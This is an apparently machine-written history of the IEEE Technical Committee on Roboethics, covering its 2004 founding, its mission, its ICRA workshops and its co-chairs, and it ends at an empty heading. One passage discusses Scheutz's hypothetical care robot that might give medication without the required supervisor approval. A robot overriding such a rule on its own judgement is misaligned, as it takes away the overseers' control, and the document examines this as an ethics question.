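# The IEEE Technical Committee on Roboethics: Founding, Mission and Leadership

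## How the committee was founded in 2004

The IEEE Technical Committee on Roboethics is a volunteer group inside the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society (RAS), an international society of robotics researchers and engineers. RAS created it in 2004 to present the ethical questions that robots raise to the people who design them, and later renamed it the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics. The proposal came out of a two-day symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in January 2004.

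### IEEE, RAS and the technical committees

The Robotics and Automation Society (RAS) is one of the societies within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Kosuge, in *What Dick has Done for Us!*, a slide talk honouring a former RAS president, calls IEEE the world's largest professional association for advancing technology and counts 38 societies and technical councils within it as of January 2010. According to the society's *About RAS*, its objectives are "scientific, literary and educational" and include high professional standards among members.

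RAS began as a council. In *History of the Society*, Bejczy (2009) recounts that eight IEEE societies founded the Robotics and Automation Council in 1984 because a growing number of papers and workshop proposals on robots were arriving at societies and journals meant for other subjects. A council's members are societies, which in turn have individual engineers as members. The council became a society in 1987. Kosuge's slides date the council to 1987 and the society to 1989, but Bejczy's dates are more reliable because he was the council's president in 1987 and wrote from his own IEEE files of those years.

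A technical committee is a group of volunteers who follow and promote one area of research. Such committees existed before RAS did. The first International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), in Atlanta in 1984, ran under a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society. In the early years of RAS, creating one seems to have been a small step. *Bringing Together Researchers in Robot Mechanisms and Design* (Dollar, Semini and colleagues, 2017, in the society's magazine) quotes Satoshi Tadokoro, a past chair of the board that oversees the committees. He said RAS had formed the earlier ones for "exploration of newest (research) areas as tentative organization". They tended to focus on a field of application, such as space or marine robotics, until RAS widened their purpose in 2013.

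Tadokoro was speaking of committees in general and may not have had ethics in mind. If the remark holds for 2004, the new committee was a trial that let RAS explore an unfamiliar topic without adopting a code of conduct or declaring ethics a branch of robotics.

### What Veruggio meant by roboethics

The word "roboethics" comes from Gianmarco Veruggio, a roboticist at Italy's National Research Council in Genoa and president of Scuola di Robotica (School of Robotics), an association in the same city. In *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, a conversation from about 2009, Veruggio and Operto define it as "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users". It is an applied ethics, like bioethics, that aims to develop tools people of different beliefs can share, so that robotics serves human beings and is not used against them. Veruggio stresses in the conversation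 that roboethics is not an "ethical chip" in the hardware or ethical behaviour in the software.

Machine ethics, unlike roboethics, concerns the conduct of the machine itself. *Roboethics*, a web page by IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, describes machine ethics as the study of how to keep the behaviour of autonomous systems in line with human values, whether by programming moral rules into them or by giving them some capacity for moral reasoning. If a robot films an elderly patient at home, roboethics covers whether a company should sell it and what the family must agree to first. Machine ethics covers what the robot should do when the patient tells it to stop filming but the doctor has told it to continue.

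In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) set aside the argument that robots might one day be moral agents, more as a matter of priorities than because they rejected it. They were looking about ten years ahead, and thought it premature to discuss robot consciousness or free will in that period, while military robots and implants in the human body were pressing issues. They also argued that unless roboethics first takes root in society, the premises for building an artificial ethics into a robot's control system will be missing.

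In the 2009 conversation, Veruggio used "Robot-Ethics" for a rival school concerned with technical safety procedures on the robots, and "roboethics" for the wider human subject. IRI treats the two words as synonyms. The committee now bears the name Veruggio gave the rival school, but because the terms are used inconsistently, the change of name alone is poor evidence of a change of subject.

In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) argued that robotics needed an ethics because researchers in nuclear physics and genetic engineering had faced the ethical consequences of their work only "under the pressure of dramatic and troubling events". In many countries, a shocked public then wanted the applications halted or strictly controlled. Robotics was growing fast, and people were already asking whether robots could be dangerous. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had spoken against thinking machines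 that copy themselves, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics was among the technologies that might make humans an endangered species. Veruggio thought such worries were legitimate, if sometimes overdramatic, and pointed to a harm that already existed, "intelligent" weapons that kill people.

This was partly self-protective. In the later conversation, Veruggio said he wanted the robotics community to decide its own future, and feared that legends about rebellious robots would lead people to obstruct research. He also called for philosophers and lawyers to join engineers in the work.

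The comparison with physics supports starting early but leaves open who should start. In his 2005 text, Veruggio asks whether roboethics belongs to the individual conscience or to institutions, and answers by pointing to institutions that had already acted. The European Commission, for example, required every research proposal it received to include a section on the project's ethical issues. A committee inside RAS would also be an institutional answer, but a much weaker one, because a group of volunteers cannot refuse money as a funder can.

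### From technoethics to Sanremo

José Maria Galvan, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, and Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, had already brought ethics to RAS under an earlier term, "technoethics". According to Veruggio, Galvan presented the idea in 2001 at a workshop that was part of the RAS conference on humanoid robots at Waseda University in Japan. Dario became interested because the engineer's job was changing. Industrial robots had gone to trained specialists, but the new machines would have to cooperate with ordinary people. Dario thought that Europe's humanist culture gave engineers a basis for dealing with that.

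Galvan then published "On Technoethics" in the society's magazine in December 2003. In the passage that Veruggio and Operto quote, Galvan argues that human free will transcends time and space, and that a machine cannot imitate an activity that nobody can measure in those terms. Readers who think the will is a process in the brain will reject the premise. Where the article appeared matters more to the committee's history than its argument, because it shows that RAS had included ethics at a conference and in its magazine before the Sanremo symposium met.

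Scuola di Robotica, Dario's Arts Lab in Pisa and Galvan's theological institute in Rome organised the First International Symposium on Roboethics, held at Villa Nobel in Sanremo on 30 and 31 January 2004. Veruggio opened the meeting. Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japanese humanoid robots, led a delegation from Japan, and Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology was part of the American group. IRI's summary of the programme lists sessions on the need for a roboethics, artificial intelligence and ethics, humans living alongside humanoids, and robots for the planet. The second day included talks on robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and elderly people. The fullest account of the symposium is the organisers' closing report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004).

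The organisers sought publicity for the symposium by announcing it at a press conference in the Italian Senate, and their report lists the three national television news programmes among the media present. The event also received independent coverage. In May 2004 Fondazione Giannino Bassetti (2004), an Italian foundation, pointed its readers to an interview that a science journalist had recorded with the novelist Bruce Sterling during the event. Sterling also wrote about it for *Wired*. A blog post from the same month, *Roboethics (What, Virginia, No Singularity?)* (2004), quotes Sterling's observation that people can make a robot behave but have never managed to do the same with themselves. His remark is closer to machine ethics than to what Veruggio had in mind.

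Roboticists disagreed about whether ethics was their concern. Veruggio reports an analysis of the two-day symposium by the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who found that some roboticists regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others cared about near-term matters, such as whether a robot helps people and respects social conventions. A third group thought about the long run and wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones. A committee inside an engineering society could at least reach people who would never attend a symposium on ethics.

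The proposal for a technical committee came at the end of the event, after a closing round table of the session chairs. Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, attributes it only to "the event". According to the organisers' report, Henrik Christensen, coordinator of the European robotics network EURON, proposed a workshop, and Kazuo Tanie, whom the report identifies as president of RAS, proposed an "ad hoc" committee within the society. "Ad hoc" probably means "dedicated" here rather than "temporary", because Veruggio and Operto used the same phrase in 2009 for the existing technical committee.

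### Was the word coined in 2002 or 2004?

Sources disagree about when the word "roboethics" was coined. IRI says that Veruggio coined it in 2002. Aarhus University's *Robo-Philosophy* (2014), a conference programme, gives the date as 2004, but it also misnames him Giuseppe, which casts doubt on its accuracy. Veruggio's own phrasing may reconcile the dates. The 2010 article says the word was "officially used for the first time" at Sanremo, and the 2006 paper with Operto says it was "officially proposed" there, which leaves room for an earlier, private coinage.

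The evidence is consistent with the word "roboethics" being coined in 2002 and first used publicly in January 2004. However, no known text from 2002 contains the word, so the earlier date rests on later statements. The closing report reproduces messages in which Italy's president, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, and its research minister, Letizia Moratti, both call the meeting "Etica e Robotica" (ethics and robotics), which would fit a word that was still new to outsiders.

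Accounts also vary on when the field, as distinct from the word, began. *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots* (Łichocki, Kahn and Billard, 2011) says that Veruggio dates roboethics from the World Robot Declaration, which participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed in February 2004, and from a later European roadmap. Veruggio's 2005 account lists Fukuoka after Sanremo, as one of several steps. The declaration is also an odd foundation for an ethics of engineers, since its main points are predictions that robots will live with people, assist them and help to make society safe and peaceful.

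### The missing approval date

There is good evidence that RAS established the committee in 2004. The best is Veruggio's 2005 text, which gives the year and names Dario, Arkin and Tanie as the committee's members. Veruggio presented it on 18 April 2005 at the ICRA workshop in Barcelona that the committee had organised, so any mistake about the year would have been easy to catch. The committee's web page, IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robot ethics*, written almost a decade later, also gives 2004 as the founding year.

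The day and month of the founding are unsettled, but they may appear in the minutes of the Administrative Committee (AdCom), the governing body of RAS. AdCom has approved other technical committees by name. The minutes of its autumn 2014 meeting record a motion to approve three, on multi-robot systems, whole-body control and cognitive robotics (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, 2015). The motion passed without discussion in a single vote with other business. A similar entry from 2004 would establish the date.

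No such line has turned up. An older list of meetings in the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Volunteer Resources* shows that AdCom met in New Orleans in May 2004, in Sendai in October 2004 and in Barcelona in April 2005, and it once linked to minutes for each. As of November 2026, the society's current archive, *IEEE RAS AdCom Minutes and Motions*, listed nothing between May 1999 and May 2008. If Veruggio has the year right and AdCom approved the committee by a vote at a regular meeting, these dates suggest that the vote took place in New Orleans or Sendai.

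The society's magazine has not filled the gap. A notice might well have appeared in *Robotics and Automation Society News* (2004), which a catalogue entry lists as three pages in that year's second issue. The entry's keywords include humanoid robots, service robots and awards, but not ethics. Keywords are only a rough guide to three pages of short items, so a notice could still have been among them.

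### Tanie's presidency and the route into RAS

Several records support the organisers' description of Tanie as president of RAS. *Dr. Kazuo Tanie Biography* (2003) lists Tanie as president-elect. The bibliography dblp includes a "President's message" by Tanie in the first issue of the society's magazine for 2004, and the magazine's obituary, *Professor Kazuo Tanie* (2007), calls Tanie a past president. Kosuge reproduces the service record of the next president, Richard Volz, who was president-elect through 2004 and 2005 and took office on 1 January 2006. Tanie therefore appears to have been president in 2004 and 2005, and to have been only weeks into the term at Sanremo.

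It remains unclear whether Dario held a presidency. RAS gave him its leadership award in 2014 for work in "extending RAS leadership" towards other communities, but the citation in IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *IEEE RAS George Saridis Leadership Award in Robotics and Automation* doesn't mention one. His part in the founding is still clear enough, because his laboratory had co-organised the symposium, and a slide in Regione Emilia-Romagna's *Compagni di viaggio* lists a website and an e-mail address for the committee on that laboratory's server.

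No document describes how the proposal reached RAS, but Tanie's position as the society's sitting president suggests a route. He made the proposal in public, presumably took it to the society's boards, and then joined the resulting committee. This would explain how RAS could go from a closing remark in Sanremo to a working committee within eleven months. Without the boards' minutes, nobody can say whether anyone objected.

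Veruggio named the subject and chaired the symposium, yet he was not among the committee's first three members. The sources give no reason. RAS may have wanted people with standing in the society from Europe, the United States and Japan, a description that Dario, Arkin and Tanie would fit. Veruggio later joined the committee, and a note in *Model behaviour*, an interview with the magazine *The Engineer*, describes him as its chair.

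## The committee's mission and the work it did

### The original mission

The earliest known wording of the mission is in the text Veruggio presented at the 2005 Barcelona workshop. Veruggio wrote that RAS set up the committee to give the society "a framework for taking care of ethical implications of robotics research". The committee would promote discussion among researchers, philosophers and ethicists, and would support "shared tools for managing ethical issues". The philosopher Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, quotes a slightly later version that replaces "taking care of" with "analyzing" and adds manufacturers to the discussion. That version names Veruggio, Ronald Arkin and Atsuo Takanishi as co-chairs, so it must date from between the workshop and early 2011, when the committee had different co-chairs.

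In the committee's mission, "framework" seems to mean a place within the society where people discuss roboethics, because the mission gives discussion and shared tools as the means of providing it. The word could also mean a method, such as a list of questions that a laboratory works through before starting a project, but that reading fits less well. If the first reading is right, the committee could do much of its job by holding meetings.

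The tools are the harder part of the mission, since somebody has to write them and other people have to use them. Neither version defines a tool, though a checklist for research proposals or a code of conduct would presumably count. Veruggio took this part seriously, and his summary of the mission in his 2010 article kept the shared tools but left out the discussion.

### The three subjects in its scope

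One of the three subjects in the scope statement that Capurro quotes is the "unintended warfare uses of robotics research results". An example would be an army steering an armed vehicle with navigation software that a laboratory wrote for a robot that searches collapsed buildings. Read literally, "unintended" excludes the work of a researcher whom a defence ministry pays to build a weapon, although the ethical question there is at least as hard. In practice the committee ignored the restriction, and its workshops covered military robotics generally.

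Another subject is "the preservation of human integrity" in contact with robotic and even bionic systems, meaning devices joined to the body. An artificial hand that restores an amputee's grip raises few objections, but if a healthy warehouse worker could have a stronger hand fitted, people would ask whether an employer may come to expect it. The same technology can make up for a function that someone lacks or take that person beyond what most people can do. The EURON Roboethics Roadmap (Veruggio, 2006), a European survey of the field, includes this problem and asks whether some enhancements would be unethical.

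The scope also includes "the study and development of the robot-ethics concept", meaning the question of what the subject is about. Asaro (2006) opens *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* by asking whom a robot should obey when two people give it conflicting orders. The question could be about the robot's programming, the people who designed it, or the people giving the orders. In the abstract, which Capurro reproduces, Asaro distinguishes the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of those who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them, and argues for dealing with all three together. Veruggio preferred to start with the designers and users. The committee did not have to choose between these approaches because it made the concept itself a topic of study.

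### The ICRA workshops, 2005 to 2011

According to the scope statement, the committee would work through "focussed events and publications". The main events were four workshops at ICRA, one every second year. The programme for Barcelona in April 2005 had seven talks, followed by panel discussions. IRI lists them in its chronology of the field:

| Part of the programme | Speaker | Talk |
|---|---|---|
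| Introduction | G. Veruggio | The Birth of Roboethics |
| Introduction | R. Cordeschi and G. Tamburrini | Roboethics and Scientific Method |
| Case studies | R. C. Arkin | Robotics and warfare |
| Case studies | P. Dario | Ethical issues involved in hybrid bionic systems research |
| Case studies | T. Shibata | Artificial emotional creatures |
| Philosophy and theology | A. Takanishi | Cultural Differences in the Perception of Robots in Japan and in Europe |
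| Philosophy and theology | J. M. Galvan | Techno-ethical and anthropological aspects of the Synergy of Natural and Artificial Hardware |

Four of the seven talks came from founding co-chairs Arkin and Dario and later co-chairs Veruggio and Takanishi. This is natural for a first workshop, but it makes the programme weak evidence that interest had spread among the society's members. Arkin and Dario also covered the first two subjects in the scope.

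The organisers of the second workshop, in Rome on 14 April 2007, offered a "cross-cultural update" to engineers who wanted to follow the medium- and long-term effects of robotics. IRI lists the workshop's themes as social, psychological, legal, medical and military. Asaro contributed a paper on robots and responsibility from a legal perspective.

The organising group grew to six for the 2009 workshop in Kobe: Veruggio, Arkin, Takanishi, Jorge Solis, Matthias Scheutz and Fiorella Operto. The blog post *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008) reproduces their call for papers, which invited work on the job market, robots with children and elderly people, liability for machines that act autonomously, and the laws of war. The call also added environmental topics, such as robots that clean up nuclear waste. The post gives the workshop's date as 19 May, while IRI gives it as 17 May.

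The fourth workshop, in Shanghai on 13 May 2011, had the most ambitious aim. Its call for papers, IEEE RAS's *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* (2011), noted that robots that learn new behaviour while they work are harder to predict. The organisers hoped to develop "rules for roboethical quality insurance, aimed at preventing unethical uses of robots". "Insurance" is almost certainly a slip for "assurance".

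Quality assurance normally means checking a product or process against written requirements. This works for some of the organisers' concerns. For example, a manufacturer can test whether a robot arm stops when it touches someone. A factory test seems much less likely to prevent unethical use, since the same home robot can remind a tenant to take a pill or record the tenant for the landlord. Rules against unethical use would have had to bind buyers as well as makers, and the committee had no authority over either.

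No such rules have been found. The organisers had promised only "the opportunity of developing" them, and a single day of short papers left little time to do so. The committee's later list of activities includes the Shanghai workshop but no rules.

### The special issue of March 2011

The society's magazine published its first special issue on roboethics in March 2011. The guest editors were Veruggio and Solis, who were then co-chairs of the committee, and Machiel Van der Loos. The committee's web page lists the issue among the publications of "former and current TC co-chairs", so it is only loosely the committee's work, but it is the most substantial publication closely connected to the committee in its first decade.

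In *Roboethics: Ethics Applied to Robotics*, guest editors Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos (2011) summarise the articles, two of which are about care. Feil-Seifer and Matarić examine robots that help patients through social interaction, and ask how deception, intended or not, affects whether their use is ethical. Sharkey and Sharkey use cognitive psychology to weigh the risks and benefits of robot carers and pets for the very young and the very old. Salvini and colleagues report a real trial in which their robot, DustCart, collected rubbish bags in a small Italian town, and discuss the social and legal problems that resulted.

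The other articles are more general. Asaro considers crimes that people might commit with remote-controlled robots, where the laws of several countries could apply at once. Powers proposes developing machine ethics incrementally, with engineers and ethicists approving each step as they build it. Łichocki and colleagues survey the literature, and Operto gives a short history.

Space was short, and the editors gave priority to broad articles for newcomers. They left military robotics and biorobotics to "future issues of the magazine", except for Łichocki and colleagues' discussion of lethal robots. Military robotics and biorobotics correspond to the first two subjects in the committee's scope.

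### Was the EURON Roadmap the committee's work?

The best-known document from these years is the EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006, which the EURON network funded and Scuola di Robotica coordinated. It is easy to mistake for the committee's work because Veruggio led the project and Capurro's survey lists the Roadmap's eight fields of robotics directly under the committee's scope.

More than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed to the project, which held its main meeting in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The document sets out benefits, problems and recommendations for each field, from humanoids to toys and teaching kits.

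The committee had a small part in this. Its chairs met during the Genoa sessions, and the papers from its Barcelona workshop were among the background material. It also gave the finished document an audience at its second workshop, in Rome, where Veruggio and Operto presented it in *The Roboethics Roadmap* (2007).

The Roadmap is the nearest thing to the "shared tools" in the committee's mission. In his 2005 text, Veruggio called the planned document a "common tool" that would give scholars a common language and a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines for different cultures and faiths. The result was more modest, and in the Roadmap Veruggio describes it as a preliminary taxonomy of sensitive problems. He explains that it could not be a declaration of principles because the participants were not an institutional committee entitled to draw one up.

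The Roadmap could help an engineer designing a home robot anticipate problems, but it would be less help in deciding what to do about them. It lists thirteen principles, including autonomy, privacy and the balance of benefit and harm, but does not rank them. At least two of those three will conflict when a robot monitors a confused patient.

How much credit the committee deserves depends on how one reads its mission, which covers only "supporting the establishment" of tools. Providing a workshop slot is a form of support, but another organisation had the idea, found the money and did the writing, and would probably have done so without the committee.

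### From Roboethics to Robot Ethics

The committee changed its name between early 2011 and December 2013. The call for papers for Shanghai, with a deadline of 28 February 2011, still used "Technical Committee on Roboethics". By the time *What Is Robot Ethics?* (Scheutz, 2013) introduced the committee to readers of the society's magazine, it was called the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics. No record of a decision has turned up, and nobody involved seems to have explained the change in print. The new name may have come with new leadership, since the committee's web page from about 2013 describes it as "in its third generation now".

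The new name was an odd choice, because the March 2011 guest editors had just used "robot ethics" as another term for machine ethics. Scheutz used it more broadly, for the ethical implications and consequences of robotic technology, which is close to Veruggio's roboethics.

The subject shifted somewhat, starting before the name changed. The Shanghai organisers had already invited papers on algorithms for moral behaviour. Scheutz went further and made such work part of the research agenda. He wanted robot control systems that can reason about ethics and block actions that are impermissible in the circumstances. He also wanted more experiments on how people judge robots in ethical situations, to complement the conceptual analysis that had dominated the field.

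The mission changed along with the name. On the committee's page from about 2013, IEEE RAS says the committee aims to provide a framework for "raising and addressing the urgent ethical questions" prompted by robotics research and technology. The word "raising" makes publicizing these questions a goal in itself. "Addressing" sounds more active than "analyzing", but one can address a question without answering it. The new text also covers technology as well as research, so it includes products that RAS members may have had no part in developing.

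The new mission omits the shared tools and the list of people who should take part in the discussion. This made it easier to fulfil, because the committee can raise questions at every workshop it holds, whereas it would have failed to keep a promise of tools if there were none after ten years.

The emphasis of the debate changed too. Scheutz and the web page both describe military robots as an early focus, particularly the question of whether autonomous robots should ever decide to use lethal force, and both say that social robots had since become increasingly important. The original scope mentioned warfare but not social robots.

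### Scheutz's care robot

Scheutz illustrates the new emphasis with a robot that looks after an elderly person who is in agonising pain after a very bad night. One of the robot's goals is to minimise that pain, so it offers to help the patient into a more comfortable position. The patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot must consult a remote human supervisor before giving any medication, but it tries repeatedly and cannot reach the supervisor. It can leave the patient in pain or give the medication anyway, perhaps because it knows that the drug will do this patient no harm.

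Scheutz asks what a human carer would do. He then asks whether such robots may override rules, whether they should have moral emotions such as empathy, and whether they need a general ethical understanding to guide and justify their decisions.

People have to settle most of this long before such a night. The designers have to decide whether the robot can open the medicine cabinet, whether the duty to consult has exceptions, and whom the robot calls when the supervisor does not answer. The care provider has to decide whether to leave a patient alone with the robot, and lawmakers have to decide who is liable if the drug does harm. These are questions of roboethics in Veruggio's sense.

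Machine ethics concerns the robot's own reasoning, which has a narrower task. The robot must work out whether it has tried long enough to reach someone, whether the patient has already taken a dose, and whether the case falls under an exception the designers allowed. If they allowed none, it must either weigh its goal of relieving pain against its obligation to consult or simply obey the rule.

The case is less of a dilemma than Scheutz suggests. He writes that robots in such situations are likely to cause pain and suffering whatever they do, but here a second supervisor on call would remove most of the difficulty. The dilemma also depends heavily on assuming that the robot *knows* the drug is harmless, and the duty to consult presumably exists because a robot can be wrong about that. Still, designers will not foresee every gap in supervision, and a rule without exceptions also does harm,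 in this case to the patient.

Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos hold that robots are tools, and that the people who create them are morally responsible for what the robots do. In their view, giving a robot better judgement would not relieve its designers of that responsibility.

### Did the committee produce any shared tools?

There is no record of the committee itself making a shared tool. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's web page for the committee lists workshops and special sessions, publications by individual co-chairs, talks inside and outside universities, and news the committee circulated about other people's workshops. Some of the sessions were at philosophy and artificial intelligence conferences in 2011 and 2012, so the committee reached beyond robotics. The page, from about 2013, also mentions plans for a standalone international event, but IRI's chronology shows no such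 event by the committee in the following three years.

Scheutz wrote that none of the questions he raised had a conclusive answer and that the field did not yet have an integrated methodology of its own. Some years earlier, in his interview with *The Engineer*, Veruggio had given a similar reason for expecting a charter to take time. He said a charter should contain answers, and roboethics was still "identifying the real questions". This is a fair defence of the lack of a code, but a weaker one for the lack of a checklist, because a checklist needs only the questions.

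In the workshop announcement *Workshop on Ethical Considerations in Robotics and Automation (WECRA)* (IEEE RAS, 2025), the organisers acknowledge that the committee "has not been very active in recent years" and date its restart to 2024, under Jim Torresen of the University of Oslo. In May 2026, the committee's web page still listed Scheutz's article of December 2013 as forthcoming.

The committee's work since the restart resembles its work before the gap. Torresen and Edson Prestes, both now co-chairs, helped organise a full-day ICRA workshop on 13 May 2024, according to *WOROBET 2024* (2024). The committee ran a half-day workshop in Los Angeles in August 2025. Both workshops had the stated aim of raising awareness, prompting debate and sharing knowledge. The topics named in their aims include privacy, security, safety, diversity, the European Union's AI Act and technical standards, but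 not military robots. Other bodies had by then written rules for robots, which the workshops could teach engineers about.

The organisers of the 2024 workshop also planned a special issue, according to *ICRA 2024 Workshop on Robot Ethics* (2024), and the society's magazine published one on robot ethics in December 2025. Four of its six guest editors (Torresen, Laschi and colleagues, 2025) are on the committee's current list of co-chairs. *A Road Map for Responsible Robotics*, by Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), appears in the same issue and sets out new steps for researchers, companies and policymakers. It is based on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and is not the committee's work. The seminar took place in September 2023, before the committee had restarted.

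## The co-chairs and their backgrounds

Up to 2011 the committee had three co-chairs at a time, and on every known roster one worked in Italy, one in the United States and one in Japan. In May 2026 the society's website listed four names.

| Date | Co-chairs and where they worked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Paolo Dario (Italy), Ronald Arkin (United States), Kazuo Tanie (Japan) | Capurro |
| Between 2005 and 2009 | Gianmarco Veruggio (Italy), Ronald Arkin (United States), Atsuo Takanishi (Japan) | Capurro |
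| Early 2011 | Gianmarco Veruggio (Italy), Jorge Solis (Japan), Matthias Scheutz (United States) | IEEE RAS |
| May 2026 | Jim Torresen (Norway), Yueh-Hsuan Weng (Japan), Praminda Caleb-Solly (United Kingdom), Edson Prestes (Brazil) | IEEE Robotics and Automation Society |

The roster listing Veruggio, Arkin and Takanishi is undated. *Ronald Craig Arkin*, Arkin's online curriculum vitae, lists him as co-chair from 2004 to 2009, and a biography from Georgia Tech, his university, gives the same dates, so the roster can't be later than 2009. All three men helped organise the Kobe workshop in May 2009, alongside Solis and Scheutz, and the handover probably came soon afterwards.

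When a co-chair left, the successor was based in the same country. Veruggio followed Dario in Italy, Scheutz followed Arkin in the United States, and Takanishi and then Solis, both at Waseda University in Tokyo, followed Tanie in Japan. No rule requiring this has turned up, but the pattern is too regular to be an accident.

### The founding co-chairs

Dario is an engineer who works on biomedical robotics, where joining machines to patients' bodies makes ethical questions hard to ignore. He had already taken up ethics through his work with Galvan on technoethics.

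Tanie's path to roboethics is the hardest to trace, because no statement of his own views on ethics has been found. He was a mechanical engineer and the society's president, and he proposed the committee in Sanremo. He may have done so mainly because, as an officer, he saw a gap in what the society covered.

Arkin has given the fullest account of his own career. He received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Massachusetts in 1987, moved to Georgia Tech the same year, and became known for his work in behaviour-based robotics. A behaviour-based robot runs several simple routines at once, such as one that steers away from obstacles and another that steers towards a goal, and their combined output determines how it moves. Arkin wrote a textbook on the approach in 1998. His funders included the US Army and the Office of Naval Research, and he consulted for Sony for years,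 working on the robot dog Aibo.

In an interview with Ubois for the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, apparently from the summer of 2007, Arkin describes what turned him towards ethics. One cause was the invitation to Sanremo, and another was a video of an Apache helicopter attacking suspected insurgents who were planting bombs. He thought the crew had been right to kill the first two men, but that what happened to another, who appeared to be wounded, came close to violating the Geneva Convention. He raised the incident with his military sponsors. Although no robot was involved, he saw that one could have been.

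The third cause came from one of Arkin's daughters, who worried more about his work on Aibo than about his work for the Department of Defense. Arkin came to think she had a point, because the designers of such toys deliberately get people to bond with a machine, and some philosophers had argued that this detaches elderly people in particular from reality. His talk in Sanremo was called "Bombs, Bonding, and Bondage", so he had both worries in mind by January 2004.

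### Veruggio, Takanishi, Solis and Scheutz

Veruggio, the founder of Scuola di Robotica, built underwater robots and took up ethics because he was concerned about public reactions to robotics. In 2011 he was the committee's corresponding co-chair, or contact person.

Takanishi and Solis worked on humanoid robots at Waseda. Their interest seems to have grown out of watching people and humanoids together. Capurro lists a 2015 chapter they wrote together on entertainment robots and their possible implications. He also lists a paper from the same year by Takanishi, Weng and others on the legal side of Japan's "Tokku" zones, where the government relaxes its rules so that researchers can test robots among the public. Weng, the paper's first author, is now also a co-chair.

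Scheutz is the only one of the seven early co-chairs known to have a degree in philosophy. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's profile *Matthias Scheutz*, he earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Vienna in 1995 and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science at Indiana University in 1999. Tufts University's *Matthias Scheutz* gives the same universities and years but not the fields. Scheutz was at Indiana when he became co-chair and later moved to Tufts, where he directs a laboratory for human-robot interaction. The research interests listed on his Tufts page range from artificial life to natural language understanding and do not include ethics.

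### Who led the committee after 2011?

No full roster has turned up for the years between 2011 and the restart in 2024. IEEE RAS mentions a "third generation" on its web page from about 2013 but gives no names. The simplest reading is that the three early rosters are the three generations, and that Veruggio, Solis and Scheutz were still in office then. If so, the new name did not come from new leaders, because the same three had issued the Shanghai call for papers under the old name.

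On another page, which lists the committee's activities, the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society mentions publications involving "former and current TC co-chairs" and gives three examples: Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos (2011); Lin, Bekey and Abney (2012); and Briggs and Scheutz (2012). Five of these people are not on the rosters, but the wording requires only one co-chair per publication, and Veruggio, Solis and Scheutz account for the first and third. Van der Loos would in any case have been another engineer. According to UBC's *Dr. Machiel van der Loos*, his degrees are in mechanical engineering, and he spent 15 years working on assistive and therapy robots at a veterans' research centre in California.

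That leaves Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, none of whom appears on a known roster. Either one of them was a co-chair or whoever wrote the page was careless. Bekey is the most likely of the three, because he was a roboticist at the University of Southern California and a past president of RAS, whereas Lin and Abney are philosophers. Bekey (2010) says in an interview in *Robots and Ethics* that his concern about the ethical use of technology "led to participation in a Committee on Robot Ethics" of the society. He doesn't mention holding an office, as a former co-chair might well have done, but the question was about his research interests. If he was a co-chair, the most obvious vacancy was between Arkin's departure in 2009 and early 2011. On present evidence, it is safer to call him a participant.

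The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh was a co-chair until 2017. It is unclear when he started or who served with him, and no co-chairs have been identified for the years between his departure and the restart.

Torresen, the current corresponding co-chair, is a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo. His ethical interests centre on care robots, the main subject of his conference tutorial *AI Ethical challenges and considerations* (Torresen, 2024). He began the tutorial by asking why people might not want robots, and gave privacy as the first reason. Caleb-Solly, at the University of Nottingham, also works on assistive robots. Prestes is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, and Weng, at Tohoku University, writes on robots and the law. This roster departs from the earlier pattern of countries and is the first known one with no co-chair working in the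 United States.

### How many of the co-chairs were philosophers?

Coeckelbergh is the only known co-chair whose main field is philosophy. Six of the seven people on the early rosters were engineers or computer scientists, and Scheutz was a philosopher who had retrained. The loose wording about Lin, Bekey and Abney matters because, if the unnamed co-chair was Lin or Abney, philosophy had a larger share of the leadership than the rosters show.

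Philosophers were much better represented among the guests than among the co-chairs, starting with Cordeschi and Tamburrini at the Barcelona workshop, and their ideas could reach the committee without their being members. In 2006 Tamburrini and Dante Marino published a paper on how well anyone can predict what a learning robot will do, and who should answer for the damage when the prediction fails. Capurro reproduces its abstract. The organisers in Shanghai raised the same difficulty about prediction in 2011.

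One argument for letting engineers lead is that roboticists will probably be more willing to consider ethical questions when the person raising them builds robots and has the same sponsors. Arkin told Ubois that his colleagues were thoughtful people who hadn't considered these questions, and that they responded well, although "part of it is lip service". He wanted them to make an informed choice, whatever it turned out to be, and did not want to tell them that they were doing wrong.

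The drawback is that co-chairs help to choose the questions. Arkin and Scheutz wanted to build robots that can work out which actions are permissible. Capurro, a philosopher outside the committee, warns roboticists against wasting time on theories that treat robots as moral beings, because robots do not exist in the way people do: "Humans die, robots break down or go kaput." His warning doesn't refute Arkin or Scheutz, since a machine can obey a rule against firing without being a moral being. He also complains that people blur the difference between roboethics and machine ethics. A committee led by more philosophers might have kept the two apart more carefully.

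### Arkin's case for robots that obey the laws of war

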